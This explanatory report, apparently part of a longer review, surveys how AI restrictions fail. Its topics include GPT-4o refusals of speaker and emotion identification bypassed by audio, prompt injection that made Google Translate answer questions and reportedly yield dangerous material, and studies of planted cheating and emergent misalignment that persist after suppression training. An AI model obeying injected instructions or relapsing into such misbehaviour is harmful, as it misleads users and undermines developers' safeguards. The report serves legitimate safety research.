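The Princeton team also tested whether GPT-4o would obey a ban on judging emotions. The European Union's AI Act prohibits using AI to infer people's emotions at work or in education, with narrow exceptions such as medical use. The team wrote a similar ban into a system prompt that otherwise told GPT-4o to label speakers as happy or angry. The user's message asked about a client's conversation with a paralegal and pressed the model to ignore any restrictions.

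This mainly tests whether the model follows an instruction. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o not to name speakers, whereas here the model had to follow a rule given at the start of the conversation while the user argued with it.

The recordings were 174 clips of eight actors speaking 12 neutral sentences in a happy or angry voice. GPT-4o should have refused all of them but refused only 43.1%. It always refused when given the sentences in writing. He et al. concluded that the sound had led the model to break the rule. That may be right, but the written sentences contained no emotion to detect, so they were also easy to refuse.

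How often GPT-4o refused also depended on the story in the user's message. In a second version, about a secretary's recording from a meeting, it refused 86.8% of an equal number of clips. That was twice the rate in the first version, although the ban had not changed.

In the first version, GPT-4o correctly labeled 84.6% of the happy clips it answered and 48.3% of the angry ones. It had only two labels to choose from, so it did no better than chance on the angry clips, and its average across the two emotions was about 66%. The experiment is therefore better evidence that GPT-4o follows instructions poorly than that it recognizes emotion well.

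### Transcribing the speech first

A refusal works only if the model detects a request it should refuse, but a speaker's voice can affect the answer even when the request isn't about the voice. He et al. played GPT-4o the sentence "I consider myself a great construction worker" in 43 synthetic voices and asked whether to promote the speaker. It recommended promotion for 65% of the male voices and 35% of the female ones.

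With 20 male and 23 female voices, chance could account for part of this gap, and some of the team's other scenarios showed little or no difference between the sexes. But the words were identical and the team had turned off randomness in the model's choice of words, so the sound of the voices must have changed some of the decisions. Training GPT-4o to refuse questions about a speaker's sex would not have helped, because the team did not ask it about the speaker's sex.

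As a remedy, He and colleagues propose the principle of least privilege, a rule of computer security that goes back at least to 1975. Each part of a system should get only the access it needs for its job. A PDF reader, for example, doesn't need the microphone. Similarly, a voice assistant that only carries out spoken commands needs the user's words but not their voice. A speech recogniser can turn the recording into text and pass only the text to the language model.

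According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live* (2026), ChatGPT's original voice mode used one model to transcribe the user's speech, a language model to write a reply, and a third model to read the reply aloud.

Transcription protects speakers differently from refusal training. The language model's weights may still link Trump's voice to his name, but the model never receives the voice, so rewording the request won't get the model to recognize it. In the formula, this lowers a instead of raising r. Transcription also fits OpenAI's rule well, because it keeps the words of a famous quotation but removes the sound of the voice. However, the protection is part of the product, not the model, so it disappears if another product sends sound to the same model.

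Hiding the voice also does not always hide the speaker's identity. The Princeton team threw out clips in which GPT-4o had already named the speaker from a transcript. These made up about a quarter of all the clips and almost 80% of Trump's. A system that transcribed the speech first would have allowed the same guesses. The company that runs the service also still receives the recording and could analyse it with other software.

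The main drawback of giving the language model a transcript is that it loses everything in the audio except the words, including intonation, emphasis, pauses, laughter, music and background sounds. The model may also no longer be able to tell that several people are speaking. A language tutor that corrects pronunciation could not work from a transcript that contains only the intended words. Replies are also slower. OpenAI describes the replies of its original voice mode as slow and stilted, whereas GPT-4o answered speech in 320 milliseconds on average, about as fast as a person.

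For uses that need the sound, He and colleagues suggest using software to alter the pitch and other identifying features of a voice before the model receives the recording. Similarly, software reportedly blurred the faces in photographs before they reached GPT-4V. Developers could also disguise the voices in the training data so that a model never learns to connect them with names.

Researchers had studied such methods for other purposes but, according to He and colleagues, not yet for audio language models. The methods may be hard to apply without harming the model's other abilities, because features such as pitch help to identify a speaker but also carry intonation, which a language tutor needs to hear.

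A developer might object that training one model to refuse improper requests is simpler and also works for images and text. He et al. accept that robust training could reduce the risks, but point out that GPT-4o's refusals were easy to bypass. Their case is strongest for products such as a voice-controlled timer, which lose almost nothing if the model receives only text. It is weaker for open-ended conversation, because much of the appeal of GPT-4o's voice mode came from the model hearing how people speak.

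The law may also give companies a reason to care whether a model retains a suppressed skill. Illinois requires companies to get informed written consent before collecting someone's voiceprint. He and colleagues consider it unsettled whether a model that can identify speakers contains voiceprints in the legal sense. If it does, training the model not to use them might not satisfy the law, and the company might be unable to remove them from a finished model.

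### A separate check on the model's own voice

OpenAI used both training and an output classifier to restrict GPT-4o's related ability to imitate voices, which might help people commit fraud. In rare cases during testing, GPT-4o imitated the user's voice unprompted. OpenAI trained it to speak only in preset voices, which the company had created with voice actors. The classifier is a separate model that checks GPT-4o's speech as it is produced and blocks the reply if the voice doesn't match the chosen preset.

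In OpenAI's own tests, the classifier caught every meaningful departure from the approved voice. About 4% of its alarms were false in English and 5% in other languages. OpenAI acknowledged that it might cut off more conversations than necessary in other languages. Success in these tests does not guarantee that nobody can fool the classifier, but rewording a request is unlikely to be enough, because the classifier checks the model's audio output, not the user's reason for requesting it.

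This kind of check suits voice imitation because the correct voice is known in advance. Speaker identification is harder to check. "Barack Obama" is an acceptable answer if someone quotes one of Obama's famous lines, but not if GPT-4o recognised his voice. To distinguish these cases, a classifier would need the recording as well as the name, and would have to determine whether the words alone were enough to identify him. OpenAI could instead block every name given in reply to a question about a speaker, but that would also block the answers about famous quotations that it wants to allow. Developers face a similar trade-off with classifiers for dangerous content, as described in "Filters and access limits around the model".

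### GPT-Live

OpenAI has since moved further away from transcribing speech first. On 8 July 2026 it began replacing ChatGPT's voice mode with GPT-Live, which listens and speaks at the same time and passes harder questions to another model. OpenAI said that more than 150 million people a week were by then using features such as voice and dictation to talk to ChatGPT. The older voice modes, including the one that transcribes first, remained available in some versions of ChatGPT.

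OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) lists speaker identification among the risks that internal and external testers examined. They first tested a version with no safety training, then tested twice more as OpenAI improved the model, each time without the surrounding safeguards used in the finished product. This should have given OpenAI a good idea of what GPT-Live could do and how well training suppressed it.

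However, OpenAI published no refusal rate or accuracy for speaker identification. Its tables cover areas such as sexual content, self-harm and emotional reliance on the model. The closest category is personal data, where the larger model, GPT-Live-1, scored 97% on deliberately difficult synthetic prompts, against 90% for the previous voice mode. OpenAI did not specify whether any of those prompts were requests to name a speaker. With no published figure to compare with GPT-4o's 98%, readers cannot tell from the card whether the refusal has become more reliable.

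GPT-Live has more protection around the model. Automatic checks run during the conversation, and the system can steer or interrupt a reply, play a spoken safety message or end the call. OpenAI says these checks look for potentially unsafe content but doesn't specifically mention speaker identification. The company also kept the preset voices in ChatGPT, with safeguards against imitating real people.

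In September 2026, OpenAI opened GPT-Live-1 to other developers through its API, promising them more control over how their voice agents speak and act (*Build more natural voice experiences with GPT-Live-1 in the API*, 2026). The Princeton team used API access to change GPT-4o's system prompt, so outside researchers may now be able to repeat the experiment on the newer model. They could improve it by also asking plainly for each speaker's name, which would show how much the refusal depends on the system prompt.

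## Google Translate's ability to answer questions

Google wanted Google Translate only to translate, whereas OpenAI wanted GPT-4o to refuse just a few tasks, such as naming speakers. In late 2025 Google moved part of Translate to a general language model, and in February 2026 users found that they could get it to answer questions.

### The move to Gemini

Google Translate relied on statistical machine learning in 2006, according to Google's post for the service's twentieth anniversary. On 12 December 2025 it began using Gemini, Google's family of general language models, to translate text. Yao (2025) announced the change for the United States and India in *Bringing state-of-the-art Gemini translation capabilities to Google Translate*. It covered translation between English and nearly 20 languages, including Spanish, Hindi, Chinese, Japanese and German. Google hoped to improve the translation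 of idioms and slang. In Yao's example, Translate renders "stole my thunder" as a Spanish expression about stealing the limelight.

The app offers two modes. "Advanced" is the default but supports only some languages, and "Fast" is for quick translations, according to 9to5Google's *Google Translate adding model picker for ‘Advanced’ or ‘Fast’ translations*. Some reports call Fast "Classic". Engadget's *Google Translate now offers Gemini-assisted translations* reported that Advanced used Gemini and at first translated only between English and French or Spanish.

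### What users found

When users entered a question in a foreign language and added an instruction in English to answer it, Google Translate sometimes translated the question and then answered it. The Tumblr user Argumate discovered this behaviour, and a post on X on 6 February 2026, reproduced in Phonandroid's *Google Traduction se met curieusement à discuter avec les utilisateurs*, helped to publicise it. The technique is a form of prompt injection, which means placing instructions in material that a model is only supposed to process.

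The most detailed account is *Prompt injection in Google Translate reveals base model behaviors behind task-specific fine-tuning* (2026), a post on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI safety. It reports that all of Argumate's tests worked when repeated on 7 February, except a question about Google's founders. Translate correctly added two and two, named the capital of France and described the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. When asked whether the model was conscious, it answered only about half the time.

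The trick worked from Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic and French into English, but not from English into other languages. When the author wrote the instruction in French, German or Japanese, Translate simply translated it. Rewording the English instruction also made the trick fail, and the author had no good explanation for this.

Only the Advanced mode behaved this way, according to Android Authority's *People are getting Google Translate to chat instead of translate* (2026). In *Google Translate PWNED*, Haines had no access to that mode and got an ordinary translation. Several readers of the LessWrong post also failed to reproduce the result. One of them got an answer in a desktop browser, but when they made the browser identify itself as a phone, Translate returned the instruction without answering it. Google was probably running different translation systems for desktop and mobile visitors,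 so a failed attempt on one device is weak evidence that it would fail on another.

The Decoder's *The new Gemini-based Google Translate can be hacked with simple words* reported that another user had obtained dangerous material with the same technique.

### Google's response

Google had not commented publicly by 9 February, according to Android Authority, and does not appear to have commented or announced a fix since. The readers' failed attempts don't show that Google had fixed the problem, because other people could still get answers at the time.

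The LessWrong author considered reporting the problem but found that Google's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws, excludes prompt injection in AI products. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains a similar exclusion for prompts that bypass a model's restrictions. These usually affect only the session of the user who tries them, which makes the harm hard to assess.

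That reason applies when someone types a question into Translate for fun, but it would not apply if a web page's owner had hidden instructions in the text, because those could distort the translation for every visitor who translated the page. The LessWrong author raised this possibility but did not test web pages, documents or the API.

Google has meanwhile made answering questions part of Google Translate. On 26 February, *Get more context and understand translations more deeply with new AI-powered updates* (Sheets, 2026) announced features that suggest alternative translations and explain when to use them. By April, users could tap buttons labelled "understand" and "ask" for more context. Anyone who repeats the February tests now has to separate these features from the ordinary translation box.

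### Instructions and text in one channel

A human translator usually gets the assignment from a client and the text in a separate document. If the document is a microwave manual that says "Press the start button", the translator translates the sentence instead of following it. A language model receives both the assignment and the document as a single sequence of words, so it has to infer which words are instructions to follow and which are text to translate.

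The software joins the developer's instructions i and the user's text x into one input, c = i + x, and the model chooses its output y according to p(y | c). Different pairs of i and x can produce the same c. For example, the developer might write "Translate into English. Keep it short." and the user "Guten Morgen!", or the developer might write only "Translate into English." and the user "Keep it short. Guten Morgen!" The model receives the same words in both cases, but its output should include "Keep it short." only in the second.

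Developers can put a special marker between the two parts and prevent users from typing it. The marker gives the model enough information to tell the parts apart, but the model must still learn to treat everything after it as text to translate, even a sentence that looks like a command. This is hard to learn perfectly because translating a command well requires understanding it, and general assistants have had a lot of training in acting on commands they understand.

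Models sometimes answer a question they were asked to translate, even when nobody is trying to trick them. Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024), in *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models under Prompt Injection*, asked six families of models to translate up to 817 factual questions between English and four other languages. A translated question should end in a question mark, so they counted how many outputs did. The rate was 90% to 93% for translations into English but only 71% to 75% for translations from English, where many of the failures were answers to the question. Adding an instruction to answer the question lowered the rates for German to 63% into English and 49% from English.

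Sun and Miceli-Barone suggest that a question distracts a model more if it is in the language the model is best at. This may help explain why only English instructions worked on Google Translate. But it does not explain why they worked only when translating into English, since the models in the experiment did worse when translating from English.

One possible explanation is that an English sentence needs no translation when the target language is English, so the model has to do something else with it, such as following it as an instruction. If so, the model should also follow French instructions when the target language is French. It should not follow them if the behavior depends on English specifically.

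### Fine-tuning or a system prompt

The LessWrong author thinks Google fine-tuned a general model for translation, which left its other abilities in place but did not teach it to firmly separate text to translate from instructions to follow. The author was not certain about the method and added "or whatever Google did instead". Haines suggests instead that Translate uses a general-purpose model with little more than an instruction to translate. If so, Google did not change the model's weights, and the restriction resembles the instruction in Claude's system prompt to act as if it could not recognise faces.

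*Google Translate's Research Submission to WMT2025* (Finkelstein, Kovacs et al., 2025) describes a model that the Translate team entered in an annual translation competition. The team fine-tuned Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google, on texts paired with their translations. The first version got better at the languages in the training data but much worse at some others. Its Bengali score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, fell from 41.8 to 13.9.

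The team then trained more gently, froze part of the network and added other data, including examples of following general instructions. These made up 40% of the final training mixture. The Bengali score rose to 45.4, although the translation data still contained no Bengali. Because the team made several changes at once, we can't tell how much the general examples contributed. But the team included these examples partly to preserve the model's general abilities. If Google built the new Translate in the same way, it would have been trying to preserve the model's ability to answer questions, so the fact that Translate can answer them isn't evidence that fine-tuning failed to remove that ability.

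A translation model can also be restricted by both its training and its prompt. The Google Translate Research Team's *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes a set of open-weight models fine-tuned for translation, with general instructions making up 30% of the examples in the first stage. The models come with a fixed prompt, placed before the user's text, that describes them as professional translators and tells them to produce only the translation. So even a model with specialised training may receive its instructions and the text to be translated in the same input. Neither of these reports says that its model runs Google Translate.

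Fine-tuning for translation seems to make prompt injection less effective. In *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation*, Miceli-Barone and Sun (2024) tested systems entered in the previous year's competition, general models and four anonymous commercial services. They used GPT-4o mini to judge whether each output was a translation, an answer or something else. The table gives the share judged to be answers for plain questions, for questions with an instruction to answer instead of translating, and for questions with text that imitated a finished translation followed by a new task.

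| Type of system | Plain question | Instruction to answer | Imitated new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| General language models | 6% | 46% | 39% |
| Language models fine-tuned for translation | 6% | 26% | 31% |
| Commercial online services | 7% | 14% | 32% |

The fine-tuned models answered much less often than the general ones when told to answer, but only slightly less often on the imitated task. An answer from Google Translate is therefore only weak evidence about how Google restricted it. With the instruction to answer, an answer is about 1.8 times (0.46 / 0.26) as likely from a general model. Someone who initially thought the two readings equally likely would then put about 64% on the system prompt. Using the figures for the imitated task, they would put only 56% on it. These calculations are rough because the tested systems date from 2024 and Google's may differ from all of them.

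It is also unclear why only a narrow range of wordings worked. The LessWrong author suggested that the successful instruction might resemble instructions the model saw in fine-tuning, but allowed that the wording might just happen to suit the model. A system prompt that blocked most attempts could produce the same pattern.

### Evidence that could settle it

The simplest test would be to send the model foreign text without instructions. A model with heavy translation training would probably translate it, while a general assistant would be more likely to reply to it. Outsiders can't do this through the Translate website, because Google's software prepares the input. Google also sells developers a dedicated translation model, but has not said in Google Cloud's *Translation LLM (TLLM) model* whether Translate uses it.

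Researchers could instead build the alternatives and test Gemma 3, with only a translation prompt, against TranslateGemma on the same questions, languages and wordings. If one failed in the same unusual pattern as Google Translate, only when translating into English and only with certain wordings, that would favour the corresponding reading. The experiments on narrow fine-tuning described in "What fine-tuning leaves in the model" give a better idea of what to expect from the weights.

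The quality of the answers could also help show whether only a system prompt restrained the model or fine-tuning did too. If it was only a prompt, the answers Translate does give should be about as good as those of the same Gemini model elsewhere. Fine-tuning might have made them worse. As with refusals, a tester would count only the questions that Translate answered. One reader of the LessWrong post tried algebra problems and found that Translate didn't answer most of them and got only some of the rest right. The comparison would also require knowing which Gemini model Translate uses, which Google has not said.

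### What the model said about itself

Several people tried to identify the model by asking it. The reply in the LessWrong post was that it was a large language model trained by Google, while others got the reply that it was Gemini 1.5 Pro. Haines took the second reply as confirmation that Translate uses a general model with minimal instructions. The Decoder considered that reply unreliable. Even if it were correct, it would not show whether the model is general or fine-tuned for translation, because a fine-tuned Gemini model could still have learned its name earlier in training.

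Other answers show that such statements are unreliable. The model said on one occasion that it was a teacher and on another that it was a translator. It also said that it had an ordinary job and spent time with its family. When asked about its hair, it left a blank for the colour. It said it did not speak French, but when a reader asked in French what a donkey was, it answered correctly in English. Its own performance showed this denial to be false, as with ChatGPT's denials in Danish.

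The model's answers to the LessWrong author also included claims that it was conscious and longed to be loved. According to the author, assistants deny having feelings because developers train them to, and Translate had bypassed that training. A commenter replied that the model seemed to be writing examples of possible answers, which better explains the blank for the hair colour. Another pointed out that conscious people wrote nearly all the text a model learns from, so "yes" is the more likely continuation. Trivial details could also change the answers. When asked whether it believed in Christianity, the model answered yes or no depending on the spacing of the text.

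Answers about the world are somewhat more useful. The model gave Joe Biden as the current US president and 2024 as the year, which suggests that most of its training data came from before 2025. One reader found that two small Gemini models usually gave the same year, but other models trained at about that time might too.

### A restriction on a product

Google Translate differs from the earlier cases because Google has no objection to a model answering questions, and its Gemini app answers them routinely. A user who gets Translate to name the capital of France gains nothing they couldn't get from Gemini, so Google had little reason to put much effort into preventing it. The episode therefore doesn't show how well Google could confine a model if it had a stronger reason to.

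Translate also did not refuse anything in normal use; it translated the question, which is what most users wanted. A stricter rule, such as one that rejected everything absent from the original, could have made its translations worse, because good translators sometimes add words of their own. The competition model built by Finkelstein and colleagues spelled out the abbreviations of two London universities for German readers, and the team generally found such additions useful.

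Google does try to stop Gemini from producing the dangerous material, so for those requests Translate may have offered a way around a safety refusal as well as a product restriction. The refusals could have failed because translation training had weakened them, or because an unusual request in an unusual setting did not trigger them. Google has published neither the training nor the instructions behind the service, so outsiders can't tell which.

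## What fine-tuning leaves in the model

Researchers who train their own models have tested the December 2022 conjecture that fine-tuning hides a skill instead of removing it. Unlike outsiders studying Google Translate, they know what a model learned first and what they trained it to stop doing, and they can measure how much training it takes to bring a skill back.

### Inferring the task

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan suggested in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2023) that a language model infers its task from the prompt, and that fine-tuning biases this inference towards the tasks in the fine-tuning data. If so, a skill could seem to vanish because the model no longer uses it where it should.

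They first tested the idea on small models that solved regression problems. Each prompt gave examples of inputs and outputs that followed a hidden linear rule, and the model had to predict the output for a new input. Pretraining included a fixed list of rules and rules drawn at random. Fine-tuning on the list alone made the model better at those rules and worse at the others, as if it were now applying the listed rules to every prompt. They then altered the prompts to look less like the fine-tuning data while still requiring the same skill. This restored part of the lost accuracy without further training.

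With large language models, the team translated the prompts. Fine-tuning data is mostly in English, so a prompt in another language resembles it less. Translation recovered some skills that fine-tuning seemed to have erased, such as learning a new task from examples in the prompt. A translated prompt contains no more information about the task than the original, so these skills must have come from the weights.

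### A wrapper around the skill

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, looked inside small models for skills that survive fine-tuning. In one experiment, they pretrained a model to count letters in a string, nearly always the letter a, and then fine-tuned it to count b. In one version of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more b than a, so the model could count the a's as before and add one. Jain and colleagues call such a small change a "wrapper". If f is the old skill and g is the wrapper, the fine-tuned model computes g(f(x)), here f(x) + 1, and f is intact.

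They checked this by deleting neurons, the individual units of the network. After gentle fine-tuning, deleting just 5 to 15 of them made the model better at counting a's again and worse at counting b's. A linear probe, a simple formula fitted to the network's internal activity, could still read off the number of a's.

Retraining gave more mixed evidence. The model counted a's perfectly again after about 3,000 training steps, modestly fewer than the roughly 4,500 needed by a model that had learned to count b's but never a's. When pretraining had included more practice with b's, the ability to count a's came back in 100 to 1,000 steps.

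The team repeated the test with models that write short children's stories. They took models that could write plot twists, trained them to stop, and then trained them on twists again. For comparison, they gave the same training to a model whose pretraining stories had contained no twists. The table shows the share of stories with a twist for the most effective of three ways of suppressing twists.

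| Training steps on stories with twists | 0 | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that had learned twists | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Model that had never seen them | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Both models started at the same rate, but the one that had once written twists improved faster. The percentages are rough, since nearly all are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests the team judged only about 16 stories each time. The training loss is better evidence. It fell quickly, within 30 to 300 steps, in the models that had once written twists, and it never fell as low in the comparison models.

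Retraining a model on twists can teach it twists as well as uncover them. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by using facts about invented people. The model learned the birthdays, employers and other details of 100,000 people and practised answering questions about them. It then trained on questions about 20,000 new people, and within 150 steps its accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

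To see whether the facts were still there, Zheng and colleagues retrained the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. The people were invented and their details unrelated, so the retraining half could not give away the other answers. Accuracy on the test half returned to nearly 100%, and to 96% even when the retraining was done at the end of the training on new people. The model had therefore kept almost all the facts and had only stopped using them to answer questions. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) reports something similar for mathematics, where a lost skill came back after brief training on chat replies unrelated to mathematics.

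Customers who fine-tune a model for their own purposes can remove its refusals, sometimes without meaning to. Refusals may be easier to lose than the skills they cover, because the model learns refusals later. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that further fine-tuning hardly affected skills that models already had after pretraining. Among the skills that had improved a lot in later training, instruction following fell by about 8 to 15 points on one test. The more a skill had gained from the later training, the more it lost, with a correlation of about 0.9.

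### How long suppression lasts

Developers often keep training a model after suppressing an unwanted behaviour. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the suppression survives. The researchers put an unwanted behaviour into a model, suppressed it and then trained the model further. Their main experiments used two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and the smaller Qwen3-4B.

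One of the behaviours was cheating on multiple-choice questions. The team fine-tuned each model on 2,000 questions with written reasoning. In 80% of them, a hint before the question named a wrong option, for example by claiming that a senior researcher at MIT had given that answer. The reasoning mentioned the hint partway through and ended with the wrong option. The team then measured how often a hint made the model switch to the hinted option on questions it got right without a hint. Fine-tuning raised this exploit rate from 26% to 70% for GPT-OSS-20B.

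To produce the other behaviour, which had no such trigger, the team fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. Betley and colleagues had earlier found that this kind of training makes models misbehave in unrelated conversations. One such model suggested expired medicines to a user who said they were bored. GPT-4o mini graded 100 of the fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B's replies to each of eight open-ended questions and classed 29.5% as misaligned, compared with about 1.5% for the original model.

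He and colleagues compared three standard ways of suppressing these behaviours:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on good answers. Against cheating, the team used 1,000 new questions with misleading hints, each paired with sound reasoning and the right answer. The broad misbehaviour had no trigger to target, so they used 500 general requests with safe, helpful replies.
- GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, has the model write several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.
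- Gradient ascent, a method of unlearning, makes the bad examples less likely while training on normal examples to protect the model's other abilities.

Gradient ascent did badly against cheating. GPT-OSS-20B still had an exploit rate of 45%. Qwen3-4B almost stopped choosing the planted answers, with its exploit rate falling to 0.6%, but it did not go back to the right ones. It got only 0.7% of the questions with hints right, compared with 39.5% of those without.

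GRPO has a different weakness. It weights each answer by A = (r − μ)/σ, where r is the answer's reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. If the model cheats in every answer, all the rewards are the same, so GRPO has no better answer to reinforce. This may be why GRPO failed on Qwen3-4B, whose exploit rate stayed at 75%. A short round of supervised fine-tuning beforehand fixed the problem. Once a model almost never cheats, the rewards are again nearly all the same, and the model gets little practice at recovering from a bad start.

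The team therefore developed a variant called PEARL. They saved replies in which the model misbehaved, cut them off at random points and had the model continue them. They based the reward only on the continuation. PEARL trains the model to stop misbehaving partway through a reply, as well as to begin a good one. The idea builds on a finding by Qi and colleagues that safety training mainly changes the first few words of a reply.

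After suppression, the team trained the models on either 6,000 reasoning examples unrelated to cheating or more examples of cheating. The table shows the exploit rate of GPT-OSS-20B.

| Suppression method | Right after suppression | After 6,000 reasoning examples | After 500 cheating examples | After 2,000 cheating examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 11.1% | 7.5% | 35.5% |
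| GRPO | 6.6% | 12.4% | 9.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 5.8% | 21.8% |

The reasoning examples are a better test of what was left in the model than the cheating examples, which could both revive the old behaviour and teach it afresh. The reasoning examples could not have taught the model to follow hints, yet the exploit rate roughly doubled after each method, so some of the tendency must have survived in the weights. That tendency may not have come from the cheating that the team put in, because the original model already followed 26% of the hints.

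For the broad misbehaviour, the team also trained the original model on insecure code to show how fast a model learns the behaviour for the first time. The table gives the share of misaligned replies. In this experiment, the team applied GRPO and PEARL after a short round of supervised fine-tuning.

| Model | Before further training | After 2,000 insecure-code examples | After 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
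| Original model | 1.5% | 13.3% | 26.5% |
| Suppressed by supervised fine-tuning | 3.8% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| Suppressed by GRPO | 3.2% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| Suppressed by PEARL | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.7% |

The suppressed models all relapsed more slowly than the original model learned the misbehaviour. If suppression had only hidden it, they should have relapsed faster. This is evidence against the idea that a suppressed behaviour always stays easy to restore. It doesn't prove that suppression removed the behaviour, because the safe replies used in suppression may have made the models harder to corrupt. Training on the unrelated reasoning examples didn't bring the behaviour back, and its rate fell from 3.6% to 0.9% after supervised fine-tuning.

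PEARL's advantage seems to depend on the model generating its own recoveries from bad beginnings and getting a reward for the good ones. The team also tried supervised fine-tuning on the same cut-off replies, each followed by a fixed correction. After 2,000 cheating examples, the exploit rate was 35.4%, about the same as with ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

PEARL also has the model write more answers per prompt, but this does not explain its whole advantage. The team tested GRPO with the same 24 answers per prompt on the broad misbehaviour, without the supervised round. After 18,000 insecure-code examples, 1.5% of the GRPO-trained model's replies were misaligned, compared with 0.12% for PEARL. GPT-4o mini both supplied the rewards and graded the results, which could have favoured PEARL, but PEARL was also the most durable when three other models graded the results.

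On Qwen3-4B, however, supervised fine-tuning held up better than PEARL against 2,000 cheating examples. He et al. attribute this to training data that directly targeted the hints. A developer who can list the situations that trigger a behaviour may therefore do well with supervised fine-tuning.

Both behaviours were also recent additions, learned from a few thousand fine-tuning examples. Abilities that come from pretraining, such as using a language or recognising voices, may be much harder to suppress permanently.

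### Why coverage matters

PEARL works by training the model to behave well in a wider range of situations. Refusal training usually covers a narrow range. In pretraining, a model encounters the same knowledge in news reports, novels, tables, code and many languages. But refusal examples are mostly direct requests in a chat, and *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) notes that most alignment work still focuses on English.

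A few refusal examples can be enough to teach a model to respond safely to the kinds of request they cover. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports that when about 5% of the fine-tuning examples are refusals, the model often responds safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. However, the training loss does not penalise harmful answers to kinds of request that the examples leave out.

*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) tests this with models that can answer a question about an image either in words or by marking a location on it. A robot might use such a location to decide what to pick up. The researchers gave five models 15,401 harmful requests in both forms. One request was for an object to place on a conveyor belt so that it would injure someone. On average, the models refused 63% of directly harmful requests when asked for words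 but only 19% when asked for a location. For requests that invited stereotypes about people in the image, they refused 76% when asked for words and 17% when asked for a location.

The team then fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B with refusals in one form, the other or both. The table shows how often it refused directly harmful requests.

| Refusals in the training data | Words requested | Location requested |
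|---|---|---|
| None added | 78.0% | 9.7% |
| In answer to requests for words | 86.5% | 1.8% |
| In answer to requests for a location | 95.6% | 94.2% |
| Both | 92.9% | 96.5% |

The model trained to refuse requests for words refused requests for locations less often than before, perhaps because its training also included ordinary requests for locations, all of which it learned to fulfil. The model trained to refuse requests for locations also came to refuse requests for words, but it refused 55% of the harmless requests in a separate test, compared with 25% for the model trained on both forms.

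Refusals carried over more easily to a new subject. When the training data included both forms but nothing from a set of requests about robots causing harm, refusals of locations in that set rose from 5% to 69%. Developers therefore can't judge coverage just by counting examples or topics, because a model may still comply with a request on a familiar topic if its form is unfamiliar.

VisionReasoner-7B writes out its reasoning before it answers, but it often failed to follow that reasoning. For requests that invited stereotypes, its reasoning supported refusal 64.5% of the time, yet the model still marked a location in more than 99% of cases.

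### One refusal mechanism for many languages

Research on refusals in different languages points to a similar gap. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 languages and compared how models represent them. Each layer of a model turns a prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers. The team averaged the vectors for each group of prompts and took the difference:

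r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless).

They call r the refusal direction because strengthening or weakening the model's activity along it makes the model refuse more or less. The directions for different languages were nearly parallel, and changing a model's activity along the English direction also changed its refusals in the other languages. Fine-tuning therefore seems to build one refusal mechanism that all these languages share, though some trigger it less reliably than others.

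Wang and colleagues suggest that this happens because models separate harmful from harmless prompts less clearly outside English. They measured the separation with a score that runs from −1 to 1 and is high when the two groups form tight clusters that are far apart. In Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 0.50 for English and 0.22 for German. But it was 0.32 for a language in which the model rarely refused, so poor separation can't be the whole explanation.

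Later work finds that much of the problem arises after the model has detected harm. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) took a measure of harmfulness derived from widely used languages and tested it on 23 languages. In most of the 23, a random harmful prompt scored higher than a random harmless one more than 85% of the time, and the measure still worked when the model failed to refuse. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, found that Sarvam-30B, a model for Indian languages, represents harm in almost the same way in those languages as in English, and that a separate, later process produces the refusal.

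The two explanations are compatible. Harmful prompts may still score higher than harmless ones, but by a smaller margin, so fewer of them pass the refusal threshold.

The shared mechanism reduces the need for safety examples in each language but does not remove it. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found that refusal directions taken from languages with very weak safety training did not reliably change refusals in any language. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) found that safety examples in widely used languages contain useful knowledge, but that models do not reliably apply it to another language without examples in that language.

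### Evidence against the wrapper account

If fine-tuning only hides a skill without removing it, the skill should leave traces inside the model, and retraining should restore it much faster than it would teach the skill to a model that never had it. Finding neither result for a skill would be evidence against the idea that fine-tuning only hides skills.

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, found that fine-tuning first suppressed a language and then began to remove it. They pretrained a small model on English and French and then fine-tuned it only on English. Well before step 100, the model had almost stopped writing French, but its internal activity still differed between French sentences and the same words in random order. If the team put French back into the training data at this stage, the model recovered it immediately.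 After about 100 steps, the internal difference began to fade, and the model then relearned French much less readily. Experiments with English and Turkish gave similar results.

Luo and colleagues explain the delay by how the weights move. With the common training method Adam, each step changes a weight by roughly the learning rate η. If every step pushes the weight in the same direction, it moves about ηt in t steps. If the pushes are random, they partly cancel, and it moves only about η√t. The number of steps needed to move a distance d is therefore

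- d/η under a steady push;
- (d/η)² under random pushes.

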